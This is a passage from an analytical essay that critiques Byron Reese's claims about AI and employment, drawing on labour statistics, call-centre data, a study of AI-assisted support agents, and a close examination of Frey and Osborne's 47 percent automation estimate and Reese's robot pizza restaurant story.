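Reese listed eleven occupations, "to name a very few", for which he said the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast faster-than-average growth, and he argued that they would grow because of AI rather than in spite of it. They ranged from accountants, web developers and loan officers to dietitians and MRI operators. Of the eleven, customer service has the largest decline forecast so far. The Bureau's *Customer Service Representatives* counts 2,666,000 of these workers in 2025 and projects a 5 percent fall by 2035, as customers do more for themselves through apps and automated systems.

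That is the third-largest loss in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, which lists the 30 occupations projected to lose the most jobs. None of Reese's other ten is on the list. This is mildly encouraging for him, but it doesn't mean that all ten will grow, since small occupations such as forensic science have too few workers to make the list even if they shrink.

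The Bureau also expects total employment to rise by 5.9 million, or 3.5 percent, over the decade, which fits Reese's view that job losses in some places are outweighed by gains in others. But the Bureau assumes in its projections that the economy will be close to full employment at the end of the decade, so they can't be used as evidence that it will be.

Global call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the first such declines in the firm's data, which start in 2009. The timing suggests that AI chatbots are responsible but doesn't prove it. The evidence is stronger in middle-income countries, where call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs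 until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, call centre jobs have stalled or declined while other office jobs have kept growing.

Revelio Labs also followed the people who left call centres in those countries, which bears on Reese's claim that everyone moves up a notch. Only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success or software and data work, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

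The Philippines is an exception. The economist J.C. Punongbayan writes in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the country's contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Punongbayan notes that hiring might have been stronger without AI. Some of the growth may be work that moved from richer countries, where Revelio Labs says the decline began. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that labour becomes easier to trade across borders "when language can be traded more seamlessly". Such a shift would benefit Filipino workers without increasing the number of jobs worldwide.

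*Where will call center workers go*, an essay not written in response to Reese, argues that "there really is a lump of calls to answer". This claim concerns one service, not the whole economy, so it isn't the lump-of-labour fallacy. People phone their bank when something has gone wrong, and they won't lose their cards more often because the bank can answer for pennies instead of dollars. Companies might use some of the savings to answer faster or to help customers they used to ignore, so the number of calls could grow somewhat, but it is hard to imagine it growing as demand for cloth did.

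Some of the best evidence for Reese's claim that AI makes its users smarter also comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. The agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

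A company whose customer-service agents solve 15 percent more problems an hour needs 13 percent fewer hours to handle the same number. Customers would have to bring it 15 percent more problems to keep the agents' hours unchanged. The study is good evidence that AI raises productivity and that beginners benefit most, but it didn't test whether higher productivity creates jobs.

Reese also cites Accenture's *Reworking the Revolution*, from January 2018, which he says estimates that AI combined with human collaboration "can boost employment worldwide 10 percent by 2020". Accenture, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting technology, made the estimate conditional on companies investing in AI and human-machine collaboration at the same rate as the top performers. That is a large condition, and Accenture did not predict that companies would meet it. The pandemic cut employment around the world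 in 2020, so that year's figures are little evidence about AI's effect either way.

### Who keeps the gains

Reese acknowledges one weakness in his argument. He told the Virginia Economic Review that if new software lets a shop's checker serve twice as many customers an hour, "your pay doesn't double", and that whoever owns the technology generally keeps the difference. He called this "problematic". It is also hard to reconcile with his Entrepreneur article, where he says AI will raise the wages of the workers it helps.

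The concession matters for jobs as well as for fairness. In the chair example, a company that keeps the price at $10 sells no more chairs, needs 50 workers instead of 100, and collects an extra $5,000 a day. Customers save nothing, so any new jobs depend on what the owner does with the money. Spending it on restaurants or a new house would employ people, but spending it on more machines might employ fewer. Competition is the usual remedy, because a rival can win customers by charging less. Bessen says this is how cheaper weaving led to cheaper cloth.

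Workers can share in the gains too, but it may take a long time. Bessen reports that factory wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution and rose sharply only after technical skills and training were standardised. He sees a similar pattern among graphic designers, where the most talented taught themselves each new technology and prospered, while the median designer's pay stagnated for 30 years.

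The US labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, recently reached a record low in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for businesses outside farming, which goes back to 1947. Workers can still earn more in total when their share falls, if the economy grows fast enough, and the series doesn't separate the effect of AI from other influences on profits and pay. But the record low suggests that Reese was right to worry about who gets the gains.

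## Frey and Osborne's 47 percent and the robot pizza restaurant

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, tried to score nearly all US occupations by their risk of computerisation, and estimated that 47 percent of employment was at high risk. Newspapers reported that computers would take half of all jobs within twenty years. In *The Fourth Age*, Reese praises the research as "one of the very finest" studies on the subject. He correctly argues that the press misread it, but he misreads it too.

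### How the estimate was made

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in each occupation. It gave them usable data on 702 occupations, which employed about 138 million people in 2010.

Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers then hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. Dishwashers, cashiers and accountants got a 1, while surgeons, plumbers and waiters got a 0.

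They scored the rest using nine O*NET ratings for abilities and conditions that they thought were hard for machines. Three concern perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often people work in cramped spaces. Two concern creativity: originality and knowledge of the fine arts. The other four concern social intelligence: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb counts as low, packing oranges quickly into crates as medium and open-heart surgery as high.

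A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier learned how the nine ratings went with the labels. It gives every occupation a number f, which is higher the more the occupation's ratings resemble those of the jobs labelled 1, and turns f into a probability of computerisation:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The probability is 0.5 when f is 0 and about 0.95 when f is 3. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk. Those occupations employed 47 percent of the workforce, or about 65 million people.

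Frey and Osborne tested the program a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it scored the one labelled 1 higher about 89 percent of the time. So the labels follow a consistent pattern, but this is no evidence that they are correct, because the test compares the program only with the researchers' own opinions.

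### Reese's two readings

Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They estimated what machines could do over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They left out any new jobs, and they also left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer buys a machine.

Reese quotes Frey and Osborne's disclaimer, which does rule out the newspaper version of the 47 percent claim. But they partly caused the confusion by writing elsewhere in the paper that high-probability occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which sounds a lot like a forecast.

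In *The Fourth Age*, Reese writes that Frey and Osborne really said that "some tasks within 47 percent of jobs will be automated". But a year later he told Hall that "47% of the things you do in your job can be automated", and he repeated this version to Jason El Koubi of the Virginia Economic Review.

These are very different claims. If a hundred people each work 40 hours a week, the book's version means that software might save 47 of them one hour each, or about 1 percent of all the work. In the version he gave Hall, it would save all hundred about 19 hours each.

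Frey and Osborne estimated neither of these. They scored whole occupations for the chance that machines could do everything in them. Reese takes their estimate to measure partial automation, which they left out. He quotes the part of a sentence where they say that they "do not capture any within-occupation variation" from automating tasks that free up workers' time, but he omits the beginning, where they explain that their probabilities "describe the likelihood of an occupation being fully automated".

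The version in the book also doesn't fit Reese's own view of history. He says nearly every job has already had some of its tasks automated. If the figure counted such jobs, it should be close to 100 percent.

The version Reese gave Hall is much closer to a different estimate, which he discusses in the same part of the book. In *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, an article for the consultancy McKinsey, Chui, Manyika and Miremadi (2015) estimated that existing technology could automate as many as 45 percent of the activities people are paid to do, but very few entire occupations. Perhaps Reese mixed up the two estimates. McKinsey has since estimated that current technology could automate 57 percent of US work hours (NTD, *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*, 2025).

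Some of Reese's examples are also wrong. He asks whether professors will really have no research assistants and whether there will be no more space scientists, but Frey and Osborne scored those occupations at 0.65 and 0.67, below the cut-off for the 47 percent.

Instead of reinterpreting the 47 percent figure, Reese could have accepted that it was about whole occupations and argued that Frey and Osborne were wrong to think machines could do all the work in so many of them.

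### Why another method gives 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn make an argument of that kind in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Reese says they used a "whole job" method and found that only 9 percent of jobs were at risk. They describe their own method as task-based and Frey and Osborne's as occupation-based. In a summary for the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), they say they looked at the tasks workers perform in their individual jobs. Reese's label fits only in the sense that the 9 percent is a share of jobs and not of tasks.

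As Coelli and Borland (2019) explain in *Behind the headline number*, Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which workers report what they do. They estimated how those tasks were related to Frey and Osborne's score for each worker's occupation, then used that relationship to calculate a new score for each worker. Two bookkeepers can therefore get different scores if one spends half the week talking to clients.

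This can matter a lot. A hypothetical company employs 50 clerks and 50 nurses, and counts anyone who scores at least 0.7 as high risk.

| Workers | Score by occupation | Score by individual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clerks who only enter invoices | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 40 clerks who also settle disputes with customers | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 50 nurses | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Share at high risk** | **50%** | **10%** |

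The average clerk scores 0.72 in both columns. The share at high risk drops from 50 to 10 percent only because 40 people moved from just above the line to just below it. So a much lower total doesn't have to mean that machines are much less capable.

Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation explain the gap in the real data. The survey sorts workers into only 39 broad groups and asks about a limited set of tasks, so it can't properly separate the easily automated occupations in a group from the others. If they are right, the 9 percent figure results partly from coarse data. It also isn't independent of the 47 percent, because Arntz and colleagues built it from Frey and Osborne's scores.

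Reese accepts the 9 percent figure and calls it "pretty normal churn for the economy". But churn refers to jobs that actually disappear, and the 9 percent, like the 47 percent, measures what machines could do. Arntz and colleagues warn against equating that potential with job losses, although their reasons mostly help Reese: firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates jobs. Gavin Kelly, who runs a British charitable trust, drew a better lesson in *Are the robots about to take all the jobs?* (2016). He advised readers to be wary of all such estimates rather than relax because one in two had become one in ten.

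### How well the scores have held up

The hand-labelling is the weakest part of Frey and Osborne's method. Coelli and Borland point out that Frey and Osborne labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O*NET's task list for that occupation includes interviewing workers and conferring with company officials. Frey and Osborne also assumed that the machines would have plenty of data. Collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs, so this assumption left out some of the work they were supposed to assess.

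The scores also contradict the theory behind them. Frey and Osborne argued that machines struggle with jobs that need dexterity, but their program gave those jobs higher scores on average. The share of workers at high risk also depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland calculate that it would be 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9.

Coelli and Borland also compared the scores with changes in employment between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7 percent in high-risk occupations and about 11 percent in the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The full range of scores predicted growth somewhat better, but it added nothing useful once they accounted for which jobs were routine. Employment of personal care aides, an occupation Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk, nearly doubled.

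*Oops* (2022), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF, extended the comparison to the end of 2021. It found a correlation of only 0.26 between high risk scores and job losses, so the scores explain about 7 percent of the variation between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had the highest risk score, rose by 16.4 percent. But ITIF, like the newspapers, mistakenly treated the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses.

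Both comparisons are fair evidence against anyone who expected fast, widespread losses, but they end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how AI is affecting jobs now. The more recent record is mixed. Frey and Osborne gave bank tellers a score of 0.98, and teller jobs have since fallen sharply. They gave customer service representatives 0.55 and translators 0.38, so neither job was part of the 47 percent, though Frey later found that machine translation had slowed the growth of translators' jobs.

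Frey and Osborne revisited their predictions in *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal* (2023). The host of the Super Data Science Podcast said in the episode *AI, Automation and the Future of Work* (2025) that Frey later told the BBC there was no way of knowing how many jobs generative AI would replace. In the same episode, Frey said that most of the jobs he and Osborne had rated as fully automatable were in transport and logistics, and that automation there had only just begun.

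### The restaurant

Reese argues against the 47 percent with a story about a pizza restaurant. He chooses short-order cooks and waiters because Frey and Osborne gave both jobs a score of 0.94. In the story, you own a restaurant with one cook and one waiter, and a salesman persuades you to replace them with two robots. The robots take orders in twenty languages and make the pizzas perfectly, and you leave for Bermuda.

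Then a customer spills a drink, and neither robot can clean it up. A small dog trips the waiter, which can't stand up and keeps announcing that it has fallen. Maggots get into the cheese. When customers complain, the robots make them new pizzas with more maggots. A man starts choking on a slice of pepperoni, and the waiter asks him to repeat his order. He dies at the table, where the robot keeps poking him and asking him to wake up. The fire marshal closes the restaurant before your flight boards.

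Reese had more support for this than he realised. Frey and Osborne's experts had labelled waiters 0, meaning machines could not do the whole job, but the program classed the job as automatable based on its nine ratings. None of those ratings measures how many different things a worker has to deal with, which is the point of Reese's story.

The story's weakness is that the owner changes only the staff, while companies often automate work by reorganising it. On the podcast, Frey gave the example of the washing machine, which did laundresses' work in a completely different way, without a robot to carry clothes to the well and scrub them by hand. Frey and Osborne also describe a warehouse company that put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could navigate.

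A sensible restaurant owner would have customers order on their phones and collect their pizzas from a counter, but would keep one employee to deal with spills, dogs and choking customers. The restaurant would then need one person instead of two.

A job that survives automation may not suit the person who used to do it. Reese writes that the job of a carpenter's helper will "morph" rather than vanish. Frey gives the example of a self-driving school bus. Somebody still has to look after the children, but that person doesn't need a driving licence. The former driver probably won't get the new job, which for them is much the same as losing the old one to a machine.

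### Which jobs are robot-proof in late 2026?

Reese told Hall that "most jobs are robot-proof". In *Are There Robot-Proof Jobs?*, another excerpt from *The Fourth Age*, Reese (2018) suggests testing whether a job is robot-proof by imagining a training manual that covers everything the worker might have to do. The manual for digging post holes would be short, and the one for an electrician would be very long. He thinks jobs with longer manuals are safer, because a programmer would have to provide for every step and exception.

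He also lists kinds of work that he expects to last, including unpredictable jobs, jobs that depend on dealing with people, jobs done on site in places like "your aunt Sue's attic", and jobs that need creativity or abstract thinking. This list is close to Frey and Osborne's theory of what is difficult for machines. They gave low scores to many of the occupations he names, including authors (0.04), event planners (0.04) and electricians (0.15).

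The training manual test no longer works for jobs done on a screen, because language models learn from examples and nobody has to write out each step and exception. A long manual may even help, since a model can process it in seconds. Reese's list of creative jobs is also out of date, because it includes copywriters and logo designers, and AI now produces copy and logos on demand. These occupations may still survive, but they are no longer protected by machines' inability to do the work.

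Reese told El Koubi that jobs would become more about relationships, "which computers cannot do". Chatbots now hold long personal conversations, so this is no longer true of relationships in general, though it may still be true of in-person ones. Frey said in 2025 that chatbots had made tremendous progress in social interaction, but he expected face-to-face communication to become more valuable as everyone's letters came to sound alike.

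Reese's view holds up best for physical work. In *Are Low-skilled Jobs More Vulnerable to Automation?*, he appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as playing chess, are often easier for computers than things people find easy. He concluded that automation would affect jobs at every level of pay, whereas Frey and Osborne had expected it mainly to replace low-paid, low-skilled work. So far Reese looks closer to the truth, and Frey now says that plumbers and electricians may come to have higher status than lawyers.

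Frey, however, said on the Super Data Science Podcast that robotics had made noticeable progress with some help from AI, though more slowly than AI itself. Reese expected robots to do well in controlled places such as factories and warehouses, but a restaurant is much less predictable. If a robot got 95 percent of its orders right in a restaurant that served 200 pizzas a day, ten would still be wrong, and somebody would have to be there to correct them.

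Developers also use language models to plan robots' actions, so a robot no longer needs a programmed response to everything that might happen. The pizza restaurant example is therefore out of date in assuming that the robots wouldn't understand what was happening. A current model can recognise maggots in a photograph, work out that a man clutching his throat is choking, and call an ambulance. Mopping around the customers' feet and removing the pepperoni from the man's throat are much harder, and he needs someone who can both recognise that he is choking and rescue him.

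Reese also thinks some physical jobs are safe because automating them would not be profitable. His example is the man who restored the fireplaces in Reese's nineteenth-century house. Nobody will design a robot for such rare work. This argument is persuasive as long as each job needs its own robot. But a general-purpose robot could both restore fireplaces and level floors, which would spread its cost over many rare jobs. If such robots become cheap and reliable, the man's job will be safe only if he does it better than they do.

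The last group on Reese's list is jobs no one has thought of yet. Frey agrees that these matter enormously. He told the podcast that most of the work Americans do today did not exist in 1940, and that new kinds of work are a key reason there is no mass unemployment. But he worries that new firms are creating fewer jobs than they once did, and he expects AI to create little work if companies use it mainly to automate what people already do.
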